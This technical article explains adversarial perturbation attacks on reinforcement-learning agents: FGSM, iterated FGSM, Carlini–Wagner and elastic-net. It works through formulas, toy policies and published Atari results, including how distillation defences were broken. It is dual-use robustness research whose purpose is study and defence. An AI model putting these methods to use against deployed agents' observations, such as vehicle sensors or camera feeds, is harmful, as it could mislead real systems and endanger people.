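# Adversarial perturbation methods for agents: Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, elastic-net and momentum attacks on policy observations

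## How small changes to what an agent sees can alter what it does

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input that an attacker computes to make the network produce a wrong output. Researchers first studied these changes in image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make the classifier mislabel an image. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which are programs that learn from rewards to play a game, steer a vehicle or control a robot, have the same weakness. They choose each action based on what they currently observe, so an attacker who can alter their observations can try to mislead them at every step.

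Most attacks on agents began as attacks on classifiers, and four kinds appear often. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the network choose a different output. The elastic-net attack adds a penalty that favours changing fewer pixels. DeepFool moves the input in steps towards the nearest point at which the output switches. Momentum attacks increase the network's error while keeping the change within a fixed size limit, and each step carries over part of every earlier one. All four use the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input number changes. Researchers first demonstrated the problem in agents in 2017 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a much simpler attack that also uses the gradient.

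### The agent and its decisions

The standard model of such an agent's task is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly more general version, in which the agent receives an observation of the state instead of the state itself. In an Atari game, for example, the observation is usually the last few screen images.

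A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, here always a neural network. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the return, which is the reward summed over an episode such as one game. Many definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a on observation s and following the policy from then on. A deep Q-network (DQN), a common type of agent, estimates a Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest value. Agents trained with methods such as asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead use a network that outputs action probabilities directly.

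Consider a policy small enough to check by hand. Its observation consists of two numbers, x and y, and it has three actions:

Q_A = 2x + y
Q_B = 2y + 0.3
Q_C = −3x + y + 2.2

At the observation (0.5, 0.5) the three values are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, so the policy takes action A. The policy's decision boundary is the set of observations at which two actions tie for the highest value. Near this point, A and C tie along the line x = 0.44, and A and B tie along the line 2x − y = 0.3. To make the policy take a different action, an attacker has to move the observation across one of those lines.

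### What the attacker changes

The attacker adds a perturbation η to the observation s and passes s + η to the policy, changing nothing else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this setup in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, where the policy acts on the perturbed observation while the environment moves on from the true state. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is wrong, a route that looks safe from the reported position can take the car into a wall.

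Schott and colleagues point out that changing one observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision at that step. Observation attacks therefore do all their damage through the agent's actions, whereas a change to the environment's dynamics, such as moving a wall or altering a car's brakes, affects everything that follows.

Current work follows the same rules. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the attacker may alter only the observation and must keep it within a set distance of the true one, which excludes larger edits made with image-generating diffusion models. *WMAttack* (2026) applies the same setting to world-model agents, which learn an internal model of how their environment changes. The attacker perturbs the image inputs but not the environment, the rewards or the network's weights.

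The distance limit is called the budget and written ε. Without one, an attacker could redraw the whole screen and make the policy do almost anything. Three ways of measuring the size of a perturbation, called norms, are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For the perturbation (−0.06, 0.06), they are 0.06, about 0.085 and 0.12. Carlini–Wagner, elastic-net and DeepFool attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the output, while FGSM and momentum attacks fix ε and try to do as much harm as possible within it.

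Attacks also differ in the attacker's knowledge and goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access and instead trains a substitute policy for the same task, computes perturbations on it, and applies them to the target's observations. This works because networks trained separately for the same task often fail on the same perturbed inputs. An untargeted attack is meant to cause any action other than the one the policy would normally take, while a targeted attack is meant to cause one particular action.

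### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, and an attacker can shift each input by at most ε. The attacker changes the score most by shifting every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn, so the total change grows with the number of inputs even when each input changes only slightly.

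That argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who then treated a real network as if it were linear around the input s. Write J(s, c) for the loss, a measure of how badly the network's output fits the correct class c. The FGSM perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₛ J(s, c))

where ∇ₛ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A single backward pass through the network supplies it. For a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, a case in which the linear treatment is exact, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

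Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the shifts it causes mostly cancel. If the signs are random, a sum of n equally weighted inputs typically moves by about εm√n instead of εmn. A standard Atari observation, four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, contains 28,224 numbers, so on a purely linear score FGSM would have about √28,224 = 168 times the effect of random signs.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests on image classifiers in which a clean input and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network had more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This contradicts the premise of the linear explanation. FGSM can still work, though, because it needs only a gradient that points in a harmful direction.

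One long step can miss when the gradient turns along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many short steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

s₀ = s
sₖ₊₁ = clip( sₖ + α · sign(∇ₛ J(sₖ, c)) )

Here α is the step size, and the clip operation keeps each number within ε of its original value and inside the valid pixel range. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the one-step method cut a classifier's accuracy by about half even at the smallest budgets tested, and the iterated method cut it further for ε below 48 on the 0–255 pixel scale. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists basic iterative method, iterative FGSM and I-FGSM as names for the iterated method. The closely related projected gradient descent (PGD) often begins from a random point inside the budget.

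In a targeted version, the attacker replaces c with the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class. Kurakin and colleagues chose the class that the network rated least likely, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

### From classifier to policy

Applying these formulas to a policy requires three changes, the first of which concerns the label c. A photograph of a dog has a correct label, but an observation in a game has no correct action attached. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) stress in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that nobody tells the agent during training which action to take. Attacks usually replace the label with the policy's own preferred action, a*, and so push the policy away from whatever it was about to do.

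This substitution assumes that the policy plays well, since perturbing the observations of a bad policy can raise its return. In the benchmark *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked a PPO agent that had learned the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander so poorly that it performed near a random baseline. Under FGSM, its return averaged over the tested perturbation budgets rose to 1.28 times the clean level. Mohan and colleagues rightly decline to call this robustness.

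The second change is in the scores from which the attacker computes the loss. A classifier has logits, the raw class scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. A policy that outputs action probabilities can stand in directly. A DQN needs one more step, because its final choice of the highest Q-value is all or nothing: a tiny shift in the observation usually leaves the choice exactly as it was, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fix in Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, was to feed the Q-values through a softmax as if they were logits:

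p(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)
J(s, a*) = −log p(a*)

The softmax exists only in the attacker's calculation. When it acts, the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

On the toy policy the whole attack fits in a few lines. The softmax of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 is about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The gradient of J at (0.5, 0.5) is about (−2.09, 0.32), so FGSM lowers x by ε and raises y by ε. The three Q-values become

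Q_A = 1.5 − ε
Q_B = 1.3 + 2ε
Q_C = 1.2 + 4ε

At ε = 0.05 the values of A, B and C are 1.45, 1.40 and 1.40, so the policy still takes A. C's value equals A's at ε = 0.06, and the policy switches to C above that. The perturbation at that point is (−0.06, 0.06), with a Euclidean length of about 0.085. B had the second-highest value before the perturbation, but it would not have equalled A's until ε reached 0.067. Half of the perturbation, the increase in y, does nothing to close the gap between A and C, because y enters Q_A and Q_C with the same weight. FGSM still raises y because the sign function changes every input by the full ε, regardless of the size of its gradient.

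The third change is that an attack's success is measured by how much it lowers the policy's return, rather than by whether it changes a label, as with a classifier. A changed action may not lower the return at all. In Pong, where each player moves a paddle to hit a ball back, Lin and colleagues observe that a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away but can lose the point when the ball is close. Each action also affects what the agent sees next, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that errors therefore compound along the trajectory in a way that has no counterpart in ordinary classification.

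Zhang and colleagues produced two results on how closely an agent's lost return follows changes in its actions. In a three-state example, an adversary who makes the agent mistake one state for another reduces the best ordinary policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random loses nothing because it ignores its observations. They also proved that the worst drop in value is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause. The constant is 2(1 + γ/(1−γ)²) times the largest possible reward, or 19,802 times that reward when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Because the constant is so large, the bound allows almost any loss unless the action probabilities barely change.

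### The first demonstrations

The earliest experiment, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, January 2017), tested whether a DQN playing Pong could be fooled, as a first step toward corrupting an agent while it was still learning. At intervals during training, Behzadan and Munir drew 100 observations from the agent's memory and perturbed them with FGSM and with a saliency-map attack, which alters only the most influential inputs. The saliency-map attack changed the agent's action every time. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 further training observations. More than 70% of the perturbations also worked on a second network with a similar architecture, trained on the same memory. These results measure success by whether the action changed, just as attacks on classifiers are measured by whether the output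 changed.

Huang and colleagues followed within weeks, measuring how much attacks lowered the scores of trained policies. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three that came within 80% of the best score. In some cases, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one qualified. Each reported result is the average undiscounted return over ten episodes, with FGSM applied to every observation.

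In many of these combinations, ε = 0.001 was enough to cut the score by half or more. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can represent is 1/255, or about 0.004. A perturbation of 0.001 is therefore too small to appear in such an image, because rounding to 8 bits erases it. The networks' sensitivity is striking, but the practical threat is narrower, because an attacker would have to change the network's input after any such rounding rather than alter an ordinary image file.

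Huang and colleagues also compared norms. For each ε, they limited the L2 and L1 attacks to the L2 and L1 norms of a perturbation that changes every input by ε. With d inputs, these limits are ε√d and εd. The L2 attack follows the gradient, scaled to its limit. The L1 attack changes the inputs with the largest gradients, each as far as possible, until it reaches its limit. At ε = 0.001 the L1 limit is about 28, enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. The L1 attack did the most damage at a given ε, but it was also the easiest to see. In one Pong frame it added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

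All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but DQN policies were the most vulnerable, particularly to L∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Transfer attacks were weaker than white-box attacks, and weaker still when the substitute policy was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the score considerably in most games. The L1 attack lost very little effectiveness when transferred.

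Sensors are noisy, so it matters whether random noise does as much harm as adversarial perturbations. Kos and Song (2017) tested this in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, using an A3C agent that played Pong from 42-by-42-pixel frames. To every frame they added either an FGSM perturbation, with ε of 0.001 or 0.005, or random values drawn uniformly between 0 and β. Noise with β up to 0.02 had little effect, and noise with β of 0.05 or more severely degraded play. FGSM succeeded at its much lower ε values.

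Kos and Song put the difference at one order of magnitude in their introduction and at several in their results. The settings they tested suggest a factor of between ten and fifty, measured by the largest change to a pixel. This range is rough because noise drawn between 0 and β is never negative, so it brightens the whole frame by β/2 on average as well as adding grain. The direction of the result is hardly in doubt, but tests on one game with one training algorithm are not enough to establish its size.

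They also mapped the policy's choices around a single frame, with the FGSM direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. The map was a patchwork of small regions, each with a different action. The patchwork remained even after they merged Atari actions that have the same effect. The toy policy's straight boundaries are therefore a simplification.

Newer experiments reproduce the basic effect. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, used FGSM as a baseline on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. These are average scores over ten runs:

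| Policy | No attack | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 355.83 | 34.30 | 118.32 |
| A3C | 384.52 | 35.45 | 120.42 |
| PPO | 426.58 | 40.56 | 130.26 |

White-box FGSM cut each policy's score to a little under a tenth of its original value, and transferred perturbations cut it to about a third. DQN does not appear more vulnerable than the others in these results, but an attack strong enough to ruin every policy's score would hide such a difference.

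Some tasks are less fragile. Mohan and colleagues averaged each agent's return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and expressed it as a share of the clean return. A DQN on LunarLander kept 79% under FGSM. On a simulated highway, another DQN kept 97% and a PPO agent lost nothing measurable. Ten-step PGD hurt the LunarLander DQN less than one-step FGSM did, leaving it with 85%. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to carry the observation across sensitive decision regions. The step size probably contributes too. Each PGD step covered a tenth of the budget, so from an unperturbed start an input reached the full ε only if its gradient had the same sign at all ten steps, whereas FGSM moves every input with a non-zero gradient by the full ε.

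## The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks: finding the smallest change that flips the action

Half of the FGSM perturbation on the toy policy did nothing to change the action. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this waste by including the perturbation's length in the objective it minimises, and the elastic-net attack adds a second penalty to the same search.

### How the Carlini–Wagner attack works on a classifier

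Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a target class t. They wanted the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂²
subject to: the network classifies x + δ as t, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

The condition on the class is awkward. It either holds or fails, so it has no useful gradient for an optimiser to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss f that is zero or negative when the network picks t and positive otherwise, and moved that loss into the objective:

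minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The positive constant c sets how much weight the change of class carries against the length of the perturbation.

Many functions could serve as f, and the choice turned out to matter a good deal. Carlini and Wagner compared seven on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with randomly chosen target classes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one that earlier work had favoured, always succeeded, but its perturbations had an average length of 4.35. Three losses built on the softmax probabilities succeeded only about half the time. The best loss used the logits directly. It always succeeded, with an average length of 3.47. In its final form it is

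f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Z_i is the logit of class i. The difference inside the outer maximum is the margin by which the strongest rival leads the target class. It is positive while a rival leads and zero at a tie. The number κ, called the confidence, is the lead that the target class must build up before the loss stops falling. At κ = 0 the search ends on the decision boundary, and a larger κ carries the image further across. Once the lead reaches κ the loss is flat, and only the length term still acts, pulling the perturbation back towards zero.

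A loss based on logits works better because a single value of the constant c can suit the whole search. A softmax flattens out when a network is confident, so a loss computed from it has almost no slope near the original image. For one such loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large by the end, and the optimiser follows the steepest decrease in the loss without keeping the perturbation small. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from the original image to the adversarial one (the correlation was above 0.9), which avoids this problem.

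A perturbed image must also remain a valid image. Clipping pixels to the allowed range after every step disturbs optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective can strand a pixel beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each perturbed pixel as

x + δ = ½(tanh w + 1)

and searched over w. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel. A fully black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so implementations adjust the scale very slightly. This substitution is a convenience more than a source of strength. With the margin loss, clipping after every step gave an average length of 3.41, marginally better than the 3.47 from tanh.

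For each c, Carlini and Wagner minimised the objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer. When comparing losses, they ran each attack for 10,000 steps, although 1,000 usually came within 5% of the optimum. Gradient descent can settle in a poor local solution, so the attack can restart from several random points near the original image.

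The attacker must still choose c. If c is too small, the length term dominates and the perturbation stops short of the boundary. If c is too large, the optimiser first moves towards the target class and ends with a longer perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded, but less efficiently, with c above 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds when they compared losses. The resulting perturbation's length was within 5% of the best for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

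*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes one version of this search for an open-source library. The program doubles c until an attempt succeeds. After a success it lowers c halfway towards the largest value known to fail, and after a later failure it raises c again. It keeps the shortest successful perturbation it finds. Its loss, max(margin + κ, 0), equals the original loss plus κ, so the same perturbation minimises both.

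Perturbations this small raise the rounding problem that limited the earliest FGSM results on Atari. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded every perturbed pixel to one of the 256 values an ordinary image can hold, and when rounding broke the attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel at a time. Their success rates count only images that still work after rounding. A variant of the attack that limits the largest change to any pixel could change an ImageNet photograph's classification to any chosen class by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

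### Defensive distillation

The Carlini–Wagner attack became known for breaking defensive distillation. This defence trains one network, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size. Training divides both networks' logits by a temperature T in the softmax, and T returns to 1 when the second network is deployed. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, with only one extra round of training.

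Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples still existed. Training at T = 100 had raised the average total magnitude of the logits from 5.8 to 482. An ordinary softmax turns logits that large into probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient often rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which stalled attacks that relied on this gradient. The margin loss does not pass through the softmax, and the attack that used it succeeded on every image tested. The perturbations had to be somewhat longer. For random targets, their average length rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the temperature had essentially no correlation with the length required.

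They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by computing perturbations on an undefended network and applying them to the distilled one. At κ = 0, the perturbed inputs barely cross the first network's decision boundary and often fail to fool a second network. Transfer between two undefended networks became almost certain at about κ = 20, while transfer to the distilled network required κ = 40.

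These results are a decade old and nobody now relies on defensive distillation, but the results still explain why later researchers chose this attack when they turned to policies. A defence that hides the gradient can defeat FGSM even if small harmful perturbations still exist, and an attack on the raw scores has a better chance of finding them.

### From logits to Q-values

Against a deep Q-network, the attacker again treats Q-values as logits and the preferred action on the clean observation, a*, as the correct label. The softmax that FGSM needed drops out, because the margin loss works on raw scores. For a policy that outputs action probabilities, the attacker can use the scores that enter its final softmax. To force a particular action b, the attacker minimises

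‖s′ − s‖₂² + c · max( max_{a≠b} Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, b), −κ )

over perturbed observations s′. To force any action other than a*, the attacker minimises

‖s′ − s‖₂² + c · max( Q(s′, a*) − max_{a≠a*} Q(s′, a), −κ )

Carlini and Wagner studied only targeted attacks. They regarded untargeted attacks as a faster, often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack for every target and keeping the result closest to the original input.

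On the toy policy the whole search fits on paper. At the observation (0.5, 0.5), the Q-values of A, B and C are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. Suppose the attacker wants C, with κ = 0. Writing the perturbation as (u, v), the margin of A over C is 0.3 + 5u, so the objective is

u² + v² + c · max(0.3 + 5u, 0)

Changing y doesn't help, so v = 0. For small c, the minimum is at u = −2.5c. At c = 0.01 the shift is −0.025, and A still ranks first. At c = 0.024 the shift reaches −0.06, where A and C tie, and any larger c gives the same shift. The resulting perturbation, (−0.06, 0), has a length of 0.06, while FGSM needed about 0.085 to reach the same boundary.

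Forcing B takes a larger perturbation than forcing C, although B starts with the second-highest Q-value. The smallest perturbation that makes A and B tie is (−0.08, 0.04), but at that point C has a Q-value of 1.48 against 1.38 for A and B, so the policy selects C. The attacker has to raise y further and lower x less. The smallest solution is (−0.06, 0.08), where all three actions tie at 1.46. Its length is 0.10, two-thirds more than the length needed for C.

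The untargeted minimum is the smaller of the two, (−0.06, 0), but gradient descent first moves towards B's boundary because B is the strongest rival to A at the start. For every c up to 0.04, plain descent in small steps from the clean observation stops at (−c, c/2), where A still scores highest. At larger values of c, the perturbation passes the point where C overtakes B. Descent then continues to (−0.06, 0), and the length term brings y back to its original value. The binary search settles on one of these larger values, so its result does not show the detour. In a real network with many actions and curved boundaries, descent may end at a boundary that is not the nearest, which is one reason to try several starting points or several targets.

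### Two versions for policies

The attack reached policies early: Lin and colleagues used it to compute perturbations in 2017. Later Atari papers write it in two different ways. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, states the change of action as a constraint:

minimise ‖s′ − s‖ₚ over observations s′ within ε of s
subject to argmax_a Q(s′, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(s, a)

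The problem as written is untargeted because the constraint accepts any action except the preferred one, although the accompanying text refers to a target action. In the experiments, each pixel must change by less than 1/255, which matches the guarantee for the study's adversarially trained policies. Like the smallest FGSM perturbations of 2017, these perturbations are too small to appear in an ordinary 8-bit image.

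The penalised version appears in Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, and again in Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

minimise c · J(s′) + ‖s′ − s‖₂²

J is best read as the margin loss, since the 2024 settings include a value for κ, which belongs to that loss. The earlier of these two papers describes J as an augmented form of the cost used to train the network. Taken literally, that would be a strange choice, because a Q-network's training cost measures how badly it predicts future reward and has no direct connection with which action ranks highest.

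At κ = 0 and with a well-chosen c, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution, and the penalised one is a practical way to solve the constrained one. The constrained problem depends only on which action the policy ranks first, so it has no κ to set. It may have no solution within the budget, in which case the observation is robust to the attack. The penalised problem does not limit the size of the perturbation, and its solution can lie well beyond the decision boundary if κ is large, or short of it if c is small.

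The shared-features paper moves further from the original aim of finding the smallest change that flips the action. Korkmaz uses the attack to find a direction in which the decision boundary is close, then rescales the perturbation to a fixed length, chosen so that random noise of that length does little harm. (The paper writes this length as κ, which is unrelated to confidence.)

This takes a lot of computation. Twenty rounds of 10,000 steps require 200,000 gradient calculations for one image, compared with one for FGSM. A lighter and common setting of nine rounds of 1,000 steps still requires 9,000. An agent may make thousands of decisions in an episode, so perturbing every observation takes millions of gradient calculations. An attacker altering a live camera feed can't pause it while the search runs, as a researcher can pause a game. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical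 Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out that fixing c in advance removes the need for the binary search. DeepFool finds a small perturbation with less computation.

### Why one κ means different things in different games

A lead of κ is a difference between two Q-values, which are measured in the game's points. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten would make the correct Q-values ten times larger, but it would not change the best policy or increase the confidence.

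On the toy policy, κ = 0.1 requires C to lead A by 0.1, so the margin has to move by 0.4 instead of 0.3. The untargeted perturbation grows from (−0.06, 0) to (−0.08, 0), a third longer. Multiplying all three Q-values by ten leaves the policy's actions unchanged, but the margin to overcome becomes 3 and changes by 50 for each unit of x. With κ still at 0.1, x has to shift by 3.1/50, so the perturbation is (−0.062, 0), only about 3% longer than with κ = 0.

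More generally, in a linear policy with two actions, if the margin to overcome is m and its gradient has length g, the perturbation has length (m + κ)/g. Multiplying the Q-values by λ changes this length to (m + κ/λ)/g, which has the same effect as dividing κ by λ. The binary search can correct for the effect of scale on the constant c, but the attack has no such correction for κ.

Korkmaz sets κ to 10, the learning rate to 0.01 and the initial value of c to 10 for Atari agents trained with Double DQN, and uses the same values for Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner and Pong. The attack methodology comes from *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023).

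A κ of 10 is very large in Pong, where each point is worth 1. A single wrong move can lose a point that the agent would otherwise have won, a swing of about 2, so accurate Q-values for two moves would hardly ever differ by 10. To create that gap, the attack has to push the network's estimates far outside their normal range. In a game that awards points by the hundred, a Q-network trained on raw scores could show a gap of 10 when the perturbed observation is only just past the decision boundary. Developers often clip Atari rewards to between −1 and 1 during training, which reduces this difference between games but doesn't remove it, because some games give rewards far more often than others.

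The attack can also fail if κ is too high to reach. Implementations such as the one Nicolae and colleagues describe accept a perturbation only if the lead reaches κ, so one that changes the action with a smaller lead counts as a failure. Dividing each game's Q-values by their typical spread before applying the loss would give κ roughly the same meaning across games.

The other settings also work against finding the smallest possible change. An initial c of 10 is well above the range that worked best on MNIST, although this matters little if the binary search runs long enough. Korkmaz explains that the values follow earlier studies and also produce the largest drop in return. Maximizing that drop is a reasonable goal for an attacker, but it means that "minimal perturbation" describes the method's origin better than its use on Atari. Comparisons of lost reward between games or attacks must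 therefore also report the perturbation sizes.

### The elastic-net attack

Because the Carlini–Wagner objective uses squared length, tiny changes add very little to it. Altering a pixel by 0.001 adds one millionth to the sum, so the optimal solution usually spreads the perturbation thinly across the whole image. To change fewer pixels, Carlini and Wagner ran their attack, froze the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeated until the attack failed. This method alters very few pixels but requires many runs.

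Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built the preference for fewer changes into a single search:

minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here f is the same margin loss, and setting β = 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner attack. The new term adds a penalty of β per unit of absolute change. Unlike the squared term, it penalizes small changes at the same rate as large ones, so the attack leaves a pixel unchanged if altering it would contribute little to the change of class. For policies, s and s′ replace x and x′, and f becomes one of the Q-value losses above. Papers abbreviate the attack as EAD or ENR.

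The toy policy has to lose action C to show the effect, because the shortest perturbation towards C already changes only one input. With A and B alone, the attacker must close a gap of 0.2. Lowering x closes it at a rate of 2 per unit, and raising y at a rate of 1. These are the solutions at κ = 0:

| β | Perturbation | Total absolute change (L1) | Length (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Carlini–Wagner) | (−0.08, 0.04) | 0.12 | 0.089 |
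| 0.1 | (−0.09, 0.02) | 0.11 | 0.092 |
| 0.2 or more | (−0.10, 0) | 0.10 | 0.100 |

As β rises, the attack shifts more of the change to x, the more effective input. From β = 0.2, it does not change y. This requires a larger change to x and makes the perturbation slightly longer overall.

### Why the tanh substitution fails, and what replaces it

Chen and colleagues first tried to solve the new problem with the tanh substitution and Adam. The attack still succeeded, but β had almost no effect. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average total change only from 22.46 to 22.27. On CIFAR-10 the change fell by about 15%, still much less than with a better method.

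A sparse solution leaves many pixels at exactly their original values, where the change is zero and the slope of the absolute-value term jumps from −β to β. Ordinary gradient steps move back and forth across this point and almost never land on it. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to this known inefficiency. The substitution also puts a tanh inside the penalty, which rules out the standard fix because that fix needs a simple absolute value.

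Their solution was to drop the substitution and use an iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Each round has two stages. The first is an ordinary gradient step of size α on the smooth part of the objective, g, which consists of the margin loss and the squared length:

z = x′ − α∇g(x′)

The second stage treats each pixel i separately and compares z_i with the original value x_i:

- if z_i is more than β above x_i, the new value is z_i − β, but at most 1
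- if z_i is within β of x_i, the new value is x_i
- if z_i is more than β below x_i, the new value is z_i + β, but at least 0

With β = 0.001 and an original pixel value of 0.5, a gradient step to 0.5004 has no effect, because the rule resets the pixel to 0.5. A step to 0.503 becomes 0.502. A pixel therefore changes from its original value only if the gradient step takes it more than β away from that value. The rule also keeps every pixel in the valid range without using tanh.

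An accelerated form starts each gradient step from a point slightly ahead of the current image. Let S be the shrink-or-reset rule and y_k the look-ahead point in round k, with both x_0 and y_0 equal to the original image:

x_{k+1} = S( y_k − α_k ∇g(y_k) )
y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + (k/(k+3)) · (x_{k+1} − x_k)

The look-ahead extends the latest step by a fraction that starts at 0 and approaches 1. Of all the successful images it produces, the attack returns the one with either the smallest combined penalty or the smallest total change.

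In the textbook version of this algorithm, the threshold is the penalty weight multiplied by the step size α. Chen and colleagues' paper uses β itself as the threshold, so the effective penalty weight is β/α rather than the published β. Their usual settings, β = 0.001 and an initial step size of 0.01, give a weight of 0.1 at the first step and more later as the step size shrinks.

### What the penalty achieved on images

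With this algorithm, the penalty took effect. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average total change by 40%. Chen and colleagues then compared the two attacks at β = 0.001. They chose target classes at random and picked the final image with the smallest combined penalty. Both attacks succeeded every time. The last column, calculated from their averages as (L1/L2)², is a rough guide to how widely the change is spread. It equals k when a perturbation changes k numbers by equal amounts.

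| Data set | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Equivalent number of equal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 | 130 |
| MNIST | Elastic net | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic net | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 | 270 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 | 108,000 |
| ImageNet | Elastic net | 69.47 | 1.563 | 0.238 | 2,000 |

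The effect grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet input here contains 268,203 numbers. The Carlini–Wagner perturbation is spread over the equivalent of about 40% of them, while the elastic-net perturbation is concentrated in less than 1%. But the elastic-net perturbation's Euclidean length is more than twice as great, and its largest single change is almost a quarter of the full brightness range, compared with 3% for Carlini–Wagner. Which perturbation is smaller therefore depends on the norm. A defender who watches only for large changes to individual pixels would find the elastic-net perturbation easier to spot.

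The elastic-net attack also transferred better. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on a defensively distilled one. With random targets, the elastic-net attack reached nearly 99% success at κ = 50, while the Carlini–Wagner attack peaked at about 88%, at κ = 40. The gap was much wider for each image's hardest target class, where the elastic-net attack reached 87% and Carlini–Wagner 30.5%. Iterated FGSM, which has no κ, stayed below 2%. Very large values of κ lowered the success rate of both optimisation attacks because the search often failed to reach the required lead.

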